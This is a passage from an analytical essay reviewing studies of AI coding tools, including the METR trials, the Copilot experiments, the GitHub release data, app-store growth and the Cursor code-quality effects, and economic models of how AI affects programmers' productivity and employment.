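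The freelancers didn't need to ask anyone what was wanted, because the instructions specified which error codes to send for a missing file and an invalid request, and which kind of request they could ignore. They could also see the 12 automatic tests that determined whether they had finished. Small web servers are a common programming exercise, so the model behind Copilot had probably been trained on many similar programs.

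*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) instead analysed ordinary work by 4,867 developers in three experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. In each, a random subset of developers got Copilot before their colleagues did. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks (standard error 10.3 points, 95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%). If their hours stayed the same, they spent about 21% less time per task.

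The companies designed and ran the experiments themselves, according to MIT Sloan, and the journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* notes that results varied between experiments. A "task" here was a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues review before merging it. Developers can raise their number of pull requests without getting more done, by splitting one change into several.

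### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

METR designed its early-2025 trial to avoid this problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI. It paid 16 experienced developers who maintained open-source projects $150 an hour to take part. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks of up to about two hours and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task. When it did, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

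The developers completed 246 tasks. According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, they took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this would mean taking 119 minutes and believing it took 80. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a reduction of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

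METR found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on familiar tasks, and one developer estimated that AI had saved three hours on an unfamiliar one. Developers also complained that the AI didn't know unwritten facts about the project, such as why a particular line had to stay for the sake of older data. Naur thought documents couldn't pass on this kind of understanding, and an AI that lacks it can slow a programmer down even when nobody needs to ask the user anything.

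Inexperience with Cursor may also have contributed to the slowdown. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* notes that the one developer who had already used Cursor for more than 50 hours was 38% faster with AI, and quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who attributed the slowdown to a steep learning curve. But only one developer had that much experience, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

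The developers' feeling of being faster is harder to explain. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may seem quicker. The freelancers with Copilot, however, underestimated the benefit. They thought it had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. Self-reports are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, and in METR's trial they were wrong even about its direction.

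### Developers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using coding agents. The new experiment covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. The table compares the experiments that timed individual tasks.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
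|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers | −56% | −89% to −21% |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

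Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to two hours each, so it saves 45% of the total time. If the developer submits only the first five, the experiment will show a saving of 10%.

Other problems made the data less reliable. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up mainly on the long ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers also had trouble reporting their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

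METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger. TFD (2026) sought a plausible figure in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The time saving was 6% over all tasks, and 12% on those where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD arrived at 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data. The calculation is rough because nobody can measure tasks that never entered the experiment, and it deliberately leans towards a high number.

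The 19% slowdown is a sound result about early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code extremely well, but it is out of date as a description of AI coding. The refusals show that many programmers would rather give up paid work than do without AI. They don't prove that agents save much time, because the developers in the first trial also thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

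### Studies of agents at work

As controlled experiments have become harder to run, researchers have relied more on records of ordinary work. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied organisations that adopted Cursor's agent. A summary on Plushcap reports that they merged 39% more pull requests afterwards.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026. Engineers who started using Claude Code or a similar GitHub agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted all four months. Microsoft engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so this is the gain from adding a command-line agent rather than from AI as a whole.

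Neither study assigned the agents at random. People who adopt a new tool may differ from those who don't, or may adopt it just as they start a busy stretch of coding, and statistical adjustments can't completely rule out either possibility. But these studies include the enthusiasts who were missing from METR's second experiment. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also found that results varied even among earlier experiments in which companies had assigned AI at random. Some found no significant change in merged pull requests, and one found a significant rise.

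Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that a merged pull request is only an intermediate product. Demirer and colleagues found that large gains in coding activity translated into much smaller gains in finished software.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked in three ways how much more value they produced, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

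AI can speed up people's work more than it increases the value they produce, because it changes which tasks they take on. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data. AI saves a lot of time on this task, which might have taken a week by hand. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped it and lost little.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen AI users may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. It could see the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

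Respondents thought AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around when METR was measuring a slowdown. The two groups were doing different work, so both results could be right, but the discrepancy is another reason not to take the 2026 figures at face value.

### Tasks that agents finish alone

Timing how long a programmer takes to finish a task with AI made more sense when the programmer had to stay at the keyboard. An agent may take longer than a person and still save labour, because the person can do something else in the meantime. The effect on jobs depends on how much human attention each task needs, including the time spent describing it, checking the result and repairing failures.

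OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeed without help are closer to this. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October 2026, the success rate doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

To see what such rates could mean for working time, take a three-hour task. Suppose that it takes a researcher half an hour to brief an agent and check the result, and that if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. The average human time is then

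0.5 + (1 − *p*) × 3 hours

where *p* is the agent's chance of success. At March's 23%, this comes to about 2.8 hours, a saving of only 11 minutes. At October's 46%, it is about 2.1 hours, and the saving is 53 minutes. Doubling the success rate makes the saving nearly five times as large, because the half hour of briefing and checking stays the same. At the 79% that OpenAI estimated for monitoring training runs, the researcher would save almost two hours. At the 25% for writing the code that serves models, it would be a quarter of an hour.

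These calculations assume that the researcher notices every failure and gets nothing useful from a failed attempt. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks agents are good at.

An agent can save time without saving money. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, and that the heaviest users used as much as $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI's own costs are probably well below list price. A programmer on $200,000 a year costs about $800 per working day in salary, so most employers would need much cheaper agents, or much more valuable work, to use agents on that scale.

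### Tasks that someone has already described

Almost all of this research starts after somebody has decided what to do. Peng and colleagues wrote the instructions for their freelancers and supplied the tests. METR's developers chose and described their own tasks before the clock started. An OpenAI researcher must have a task in mind before delegating it. None of these measurements includes the work of finding out what users want, such as the conversation in which a clinic's receptionist mentions the interpreter.

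METR noticed a version of this problem in its first trial. The tasks left out work such as design discussions, and developers broke up anything longer than two hours, which may have made the tasks unusually well defined. METR wasn't sure how this affected the result. Well-defined tasks are easier for AI, but also for an expert working by hand.

Studies that count pull requests over weeks or months account for the time developers spend in meetings or talking to users, because that time limits how many changes they can make. A 24% increase in pull requests at Microsoft is therefore a gain over the whole working week. But the studies don't show whether AI made it quicker to find out what users want, and they count a change even if it does the wrong thing.

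These studies may also miss a bottleneck that takes time to appear. Most software teams have a backlog of bugs to fix and requested features to build. According to LeadDev, organisations ask Cursor's agent to add documentation, reorganise large files and run tests, among other things, and this sort of work often sits in a backlog. A team with six months of such work can code faster without asking users anything new. If finding out what users want is the bottleneck, it will slow the team only when the backlog runs low, which could be after a four-month study has ended.

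These results neither confirm nor refute the claim that finding out what users want is the hard part, because nobody had to question a client in the tasks studied. For the same reason, neither the 19% slowdown nor the 56% reduction shows whether AI can replace programmers.

### From hours saved to jobs

Measuring how much faster AI makes a task can show how many hours of labour a fixed amount of work needs. Meyer and colleagues found that Microsoft developers spent about 30% of their day coding and debugging, or about 12 hours of a 40-hour week. If AI cuts the time for that work and leaves everything else unchanged, the savings are as follows.

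| Reduction in coding and debugging time | Hours saved per week | Possible increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (METR's new developers) | 0.5 | 1% |
| 18% (METR's returning developers) | 2.2 | 6% |
| 56% (the freelancers with Copilot) | 6.7 | 20% |
| 67% (three times as fast) | 8.0 | 25% |

In the last row, 80 programmers could do the work of 100, so a firm would need 25% more work to keep all 100. An experiment on individual tasks can't show whether firms will get that extra work, because it doesn't change the price of software or what customers buy.

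The table could also be wrong about the rest of the week. AI might speed up meetings and documentation too, or programmers might spend the hours they save reviewing their colleagues' AI-written code. This extra reviewing is easy to miss in an experiment that gives one person AI and times only them.

Employers also take longer to react than experiments last. During these trials, the people with and without AI kept working for the same firms or on the same projects, and nobody reorganised a team to take advantage of the time saved. When OpenAI surveyed 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that makes such agents, but the answer shows that some people already regard agents as a substitute for a large part of a team.

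### Why bigger gains for novices may not get them hired

In the autocomplete experiments, less experienced programmers gained the most. Freelancers with fewer years of experience saved more time, although that estimate was uncertain. At the three companies, less experienced developers were more likely to use Copilot and more productive with it. These results could suggest that AI makes beginners a better bargain for employers.

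Suppose a firm needs 30 tasks done each week and has two senior programmers who each finish ten and two beginners who each finish five. AI then raises a senior's output to 11 and a beginner's to 8. The beginners have gained 60% and the seniors only 10%, yet the two seniors and one beginner can now finish all 30 tasks, so the firm doesn't need the other beginner. It could instead keep one senior and employ three beginners, who together could finish 35 tasks. The better choice depends on what each person costs and how much of the work only a senior can do. If customers wanted 38 tasks a week, the firm would have enough work to keep all four of its original programmers.

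A senior programmer can give a beginner's tasks directly to an agent, whereas with autocomplete the firm still had to employ somebody to accept the suggestions. A beginner therefore has to be worth more to the firm than the agent, not just more than a beginner without AI.

Experienced developers seem to be better at describing a task well enough to delegate it. In Sarkar's data, they accepted more of the code Cursor's agent wrote. They were also more likely to have it draw up a plan first, and RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that people who planned first accepted more of the agent's work in general. Experienced developers may accept more code because they give clearer instructions, or just because they are less careful.

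Beginners who use AI may also learn less about the code they produce. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly gave some students an agent that edited the code directly and the rest a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, and the novices among them did as well as those who knew more about web programming. But the agent users scored much lower on questions about their own code, and the novices among them did worse than the more knowledgeable students. When everyone had to add features without the agent, the students who had used it did little better than the others.

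The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, and students working for extra credit may be less careful than employees. Still, an employer who looked only at the finished game couldn't have told the novices from the experts. The difference between them matters a great deal if the firm needs somebody who can explain the program, notice when the agent has misunderstood the request, and take responsibility for fixing it. Firms also hire beginners partly so that they will become experts, and a beginner who delivers working code without understanding it may take longer to become one.

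## How gains in coding shrink before software is released

Making coding extremely fast can have only a modest effect on how much software people finish. We can calculate the effect with Amdahl's law, which Brooks applied to programming tools in general. Suppose coding takes 30% of the work, about the share that Microsoft developers reported for coding and debugging. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the job takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, and output rises by 37%. If coding becomes instant, output rises by 43%, only six percentage points more.

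The law assumes that people can move the hours they save to the rest of the work. A programmer with a 40-hour week might spend 12 hours coding and 28 on everything else. If coding became instant, all 40 hours could go to everything else, and the programmer would finish 1.43 times as much work (40/28). But if only a senior colleague can approve changes, and that colleague is already busy, the programmer can produce far more code without the team finishing any more software. The effect of faster coding therefore depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of human work at later stages.

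### Six layers of production

Demirer and colleagues built a model to estimate this, dividing software production into six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves with a short description. A release is a numbered version of the program, packaged for people to use. Each layer after the first combines the previous layer's output with additional work, such as checking the changes or deciding how they fit together. A person, an AI tool or both can do this work.

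Suppose AI multiplies the output of one layer by *A*, while the effort at the next layer stays the same. The next layer's output then rises by a factor of

(*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is the weight of the layer below, meaning the percentage by which output rises when the supply from below rises by one percent. The elasticity of substitution between that supply and the effort at the next layer is *σ*. When *σ* is below 1, extra code is worth little without extra effort to check and combine it. As *A* grows without limit, the factor approaches

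(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. With an illustrative weight of one half, doubling the amount of code multiplies the next layer's output by (0.5 × 2^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.21. Unlimited code multiplies it by 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so all the code beyond the first doubling adds only about five percentage points to the gain.

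The limit depends heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible gain at the next layer, with a weight of one half |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 700% |
| 1 or more | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is identical to Amdahl's law, with *θ* in place of coding's share of the work. The estimated elasticity of 0.25 implies smaller gains than Amdahl's law does.

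Demirer and colleagues estimate the weight at 0.75. At that value, doubling the code raises the next layer's output by 43%, and unlimited code raises it by 59%. But code has to pass through five steps to become a release, and each step absorbs part of the gain. Applying the formula five times shows that even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. In this model, a tool can raise releases by more than that only if it helps with the later layers.

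They estimated the weight and the elasticity from the effects of autocomplete, because it helps only with writing code. They assumed that both were the same at every layer, then chose the pair that best matched how the gain shrank. The estimated elasticity is low because most of the gain disappeared at the first step, as it does when the layers are strong complements. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% but the number of files by only 51%.

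Lines of code are the least reliable measure, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers using autocomplete accept or reject each suggestion themselves, and that wordiness can't explain why gains keep shrinking at higher layers. These points defend the general pattern well but the exact figure less well, and the researchers themselves call their model highly stylised. The elasticity describes how code and later effort combine within a project, not how many programmers a firm would hire if AI became cheaper.

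### What happened on GitHub

The data cover more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and early 2026. Demirer and colleagues combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's confidential records of who used Copilot. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had never adopted it but had submitted a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They looked a year back because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. They then compared how much each person's weekly output changed from its earlier average.

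The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the effects of the three kinds of tool.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
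| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | +30% |

Developers who adopted supervised agents increased their releases by about twice as much as the model allows for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help with later layers, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. Independent agents had a larger effect on pull requests than on commits, probably because they create the pull requests themselves.

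To check how much of the increase came from people adopting AI just as they got busier, the researchers applied the same method to developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Those developers made 23% more commits. Even if Docker caused none of that increase, it is much smaller than the 109% increase for supervised agents.

The 180% figure combines developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with others who adopted agents in 2025, so it isn't the measured gain of any one group. It also averages individual percentages, which gives a lot of weight to people who rarely code. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Supervised agents raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217% among the least active quarter.

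The figure for releases is less certain. Most developers had published no releases in the weeks before adoption, and the study excluded them because a percentage change from zero can't be calculated. It therefore misses anyone whom AI helped to publish a first release. The effect also varied by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to roughly zero for Copilot's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex. The 30% total includes no gain from independent agents, because they can't publish a release on their own.

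Counting releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year if AI doubles the number of features in each. Some of the apparent shrinkage may therefore come from fixed release schedules. This objection doesn't apply to pull requests, however, and their total increase was already smaller than that of commits.

### More apps, but no more use

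People who publish software also need users. Demirer and colleagues examined four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (for browser extensions), and SourceForge (an older site for desktop programs).

Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps per month fell for years to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. There was little change on SourceForge.

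Other estimates of the growth in new apps on Apple's App Store are similar. Sensor Tower, a firm that analyses app markets, counted about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). Downloads rose by only 2% (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*).

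Demirer and colleagues also added up how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings in Apple's store and downloads in Google's and Chrome's. The total was flat or falling in all three stores. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. In Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

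The researchers' conclusion that the extra apps brought users little benefit, even by giving them a better choice, is stronger than the evidence supports. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps reach ten ratings. Some people may have found an app that suits them better than their old one, without spending more time on apps in total. Ratings and downloads also don't measure how useful an app is to the people who have it.

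There are at least two explanations for the flat totals. The new apps may be worse, perhaps because their makers never found out whether anybody wanted them. This would fit the programmers' argument, since AI would have made apps easier to build without making it easier to find out what to build. Or the apps may be just as good, but people have limited attention and can't find them all. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. Their figures run only to early 2026, so some of the apps may still find an audience.

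App stores are a poor guide to most programmers' work. A hospital's scheduling system, a bank's payment software and the clinic's cancellation program never appear in one. Such software has users waiting before anyone writes it, so its makers have to fit it to how those users work rather than win attention in a crowded store.

### A bottleneck after the code

The GitHub results show that coding was only one of several limits on releases. They don't prove that coding was never the hard part, as people who believe that programmers are safe might claim. The study, like the timed experiments, leaves out elicitation, so it can only reveal bottlenecks that come after somebody has started writing code.

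The developers didn't seem short of things to build. They went on making many more commits for at least 30 weeks, but if they had been waiting for requirements, faster coding would soon have left them with nothing to write. This is weak evidence against the argument, because developers on public projects often build tools for themselves or other programmers and may already know what their users want. They may also have been working through a backlog.

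The later layers may include some work on requirements. A developer might write a feature, show it to a few users, discover that they wanted something else and start again. The study would record a lot of code and no release, just as it would if the developer were waiting for a colleague to review the code. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record why each piece of work stopped before release.

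Demirer says in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article on MIT Sloan's website, that part of the bottleneck consists of "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI isn't good at. The article recommends making teams smaller first, then moving resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software. A company could retrain staff for this work, hire new people, or keep all its developers and run more teams. Most of these choices would keep technical people employed, at least for a while, but none depends on their skill at interviewing clients.

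The results may also differ for private software, which is what most companies build. In November 2025, the researchers' method identified only 24% of the people who used GitHub's independent agent, because the rest left no trace in public projects. Among those it identified, public projects accounted for 73% of their use of the agent. The study therefore covers most of what these people did with the agent, but it could miss a very different pattern among the rest. Companies often require a second person to approve every change, which could make the bottleneck worse. But they can also assign more people to review changes, which volunteer projects can't easily do.

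### Code that becomes harder to change

Code that a team adds quickly can slow down its later work, an effect the layered model leaves out. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied this by comparing 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. The study dated each project's adoption from the configuration files that developers add to guide Cursor's AI.

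In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months, that gain had disappeared. The changes over the whole period after adoption were as follows.

| Measure | Change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not statistically significant) |
| Lines of code added | +29% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% |
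| Complexity of the code | +42% |

The warnings covered possible faults, security problems and code hard to maintain. The complexity score estimates how hard code is to understand. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted, unlike the extra speed.

Much of this was due to size, since a bigger program contains more code for a checker to flag. When He and colleagues took size into account, Cursor had no clear effect on the number of warnings, but it still made code about 9% more complex. They also found that projects whose code became more complex, or gathered more warnings, added less code afterwards. An early gain could therefore slow later work, because people have to understand a program before they can safely change it.

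The rise in complexity probably doesn't explain why the gain vanished so quickly. By He and colleagues' estimate, complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel out the benefit of Cursor, far more than it did. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped. Where developers kept updating their Cursor configuration files, which suggests they were still using it, projects continued to add code faster.

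Demirer and colleagues studied newer tools and found that the effect of supervised agents on commits lasted for the full 30 weeks. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. The earlier finding that the gain disappears is therefore probably out of date. The finding that code becomes more complex is harder to dismiss, because Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from how much people used the finished apps. Today's agents may write simpler code, or may handle complex code so well that it matters less whether people can follow it, though it still matters a great deal if people have to approve the changes.

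### If AI takes over the later stages

The layered model limits output only because human effort at the later stages stays the same. If AI doubles both the amount of code and the amount of checking, output doubles. If AI can do all the later work without human review, the model puts no upper limit on output.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI can already take over one of these stages, because agents can find defects, enforce a consistent style and keep a team informed about changes more cheaply than human reviewers. If companies let agents write code but still require a person to inspect all of it, review becomes the next bottleneck. The paper draws on existing research and contains no new experiment. Its argument is strongest for routine changes, such as updating a library that has good tests. It is weaker where the risk is that code correctly implements the wrong behavior,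 because an agent that misunderstood the clinic's rule about late cancellations might approve code based on the same misunderstanding.

AI may also take over a step before it becomes better than people at it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps in which AI can do several neighbouring steps in one go. Suppose an agent writes a code change and fixes whatever the tests uncover, but a person is better at choosing what to test. The person needs 20 minutes to choose the tests and another 25 to read the agent's work and explain the choice. If the agent chooses, its weaker tests mean a person spends 15 extra minutes on repairs, but the firm still saves 30 minutes overall.

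This makes a human task's position in the process as important as its difficulty. A review in the middle of a series of automated steps is a likely candidate for removal because it interrupts the agent. A conversation with a client at the start interrupts less, so a firm gains less by removing it. People may therefore go on finding out what users want for longer than they go on reviewing code, even if AI could do both. But agents increasingly show users a draft and ask for corrections, which moves some of that conversation into the middle of the process.

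### Why the remaining work can become more valuable

As long as people remain essential, automating the rest of their job can make them more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) starts from a model named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the product. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and spending longer on a task improves it. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others.

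Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. If a worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks and produces *a* units of quality per hour, the value of the work is (*ah*/*n*)^*n*. If machines then do *k* of the tasks at quality *m*, it becomes

*m*^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

For example, suppose a programmer spends 10 hours a week each on working out requirements, coding, reviewing and releasing software. If each hour adds one unit of quality to a task, the value of the week's work is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. If AI takes over the coding and does it equally well, the programmer can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three tasks, and the value rises to about 23,700. Even if the AI codes only half as well as the programmer did, the value rises to about 11,900, because the gains in the other tasks outweigh the loss in coding quality.

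If AI does everything except work out the requirements, the programmer can spend all 40 hours on them, and the value is 10 × 10 × 10 × 40 = 40,000. If a machine also did the requirements at quality 10, the value would fall back to 10,000. The firm would therefore have a strong reason to keep the programmer, even though AI could do three quarters of the job. Common measures of AI's threat to an occupation add up the tasks AI can do. Gans and Goldfarb argue that these measures overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other like this.

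This is the best economic case for thinking that a bottleneck protects the people who work at it. But it holds only if extra time keeps improving the work. A programmer who spends four times as long with the clinic's receptionists won't produce requirements that are four times as good. After a day or two, the receptionists will have told the programmer nearly everything they know, and the doctors and the manager will have to settle the remaining questions.

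The firm can also use the saved time to get the same work from fewer programmers. Once AI does the coding, a programmer could do the other three tasks as well as before in 30 hours instead of 40, so three programmers could do the work of four. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* suggests that lawyers might use the time AI saves them to serve clients better, or might just have less to do. Which one happens depends partly on whether customers want more or better work at the new price.

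The protection also ends if AI learns to do the last task. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the remaining steps, while automating all of them lowers it. Imas adds that firms have the most to gain from automating the last task. A firm may not spend $10 million to automate one task while a worker still has 19 others to do, because it would have to keep paying the worker. When only one task is left, the same $10 million could eliminate the whole salary.

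Programmers' pay could therefore rise for years as AI takes over more of their work, and then fall suddenly. Rising pay for people who are good at finding out what users want would show that firms currently need them, but it would also give AI companies a reason to automate that work next.

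## Whether cheaper software means more programmers or fewer

If AI lets three programmers do the work of four, the fourth keeps a job only if customers buy a third more software. The argument that programmers are safe depends on demand growing enough to keep them employed.

Economists call the demand for workers a derived demand, because employers want what the workers produce. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant, which hires waiters only to get orders taken and mistakes corrected. Cheaper AI therefore has two opposite effects on jobs. Firms use AI in place of some workers, which is the substitution effect. But their products also get cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more workers, which is the scale effect.

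### When labour is the only cost

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the simplest case. Suppose labour is the only cost of making software, and competition forces suppliers to pass on any savings. If each programmer is paid *w* and produces *A* units of software, the price of a unit is *w*/*A*. Customers buy *D* units at that price, so the number of programmers needed is

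*L* = *D*(*w*/*A*) / *A*

When productivity *A* rises by 1%, the price falls by about 1% and purchases rise by *ε* percent, where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand. Each programmer also produces 1% more, so employment changes by about *ε* − 1 percent. Employment rises if *ε* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

For larger changes, if productivity rises by a factor *g* and the elasticity stays constant, employment changes by a factor of *g*^(*ε* − 1). Suppose AI makes programmers 50% more productive. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises by about 22%, since 1.5^0.5 is 1.22. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls by about 18%. Customers buy 84% more software in the first case and 22% more in the second, so employment can fall even when sales grow. In this simple case, employment rises only if customers spend more money on software in total, because all of that money goes on wages.

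The result also depends on whether the savings reach customers. *More Lazy Employment Thinking*, an essay on the blog Continuations, points out that a monopolist can keep much of the savings as profit, in which case sales grow less. There is some evidence that customers do benefit. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found that US industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because their labour and materials cost less. But this is a correlation across the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about software suppliers.

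### When AI is a separate cost

The simple case treats AI as a free tool that makes programmers faster. Coding agents cost money and can do whole tasks, so it is often more realistic to treat AI as a second input that firms buy alongside programmers' time. If the price of AI falls slightly and wages stay the same, then

percentage change in programmers' jobs ≈ *s* × (*ε* − *σ*) × percentage fall in the price of AI

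Here *s* is AI's share of the cost of making software, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between AI and programmers. Employment rises if the price elasticity of demand is greater than *σ*, so if AI is a poor substitute for programmers, demand doesn't have to be very elastic. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and later human effort. If *σ* were that low, a price elasticity of 0.5 would be enough for employment to rise.

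If AI instead makes each programmer more productive, employment rises only if

(1 − *s*) × *ε* + *s* × *σ* > 1

This condition is stricter than the one for cheaper AI whenever the elasticity of substitution is below 1. With AI at 20% of costs and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, the price elasticity would have to exceed about 1.19, instead of 0.25. This is because more productive programmers need fewer hours for each piece of software. When AI that can't easily replace programmers gets cheaper, each piece takes almost as many hours as before, and customers buy more pieces.

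The table shows how employment changes if the cost of making software falls by a fifth. It assumes that both elasticities stay constant.

| Price elasticity of demand | AI gets cheaper and is a poor substitute (*σ* = 0.25) | AI gets cheaper and is a good substitute (*σ* = 3) | Programmers become more productive, and labour is the only cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +6% | −43% | −11% |
| 1.5 | +32% | −28% | +12% |
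| 4 | +131% | +25% | +95% |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the same fall in cost could raise employment by a third or cut it by more than a quarter, depending on how easily AI replaces programmers.

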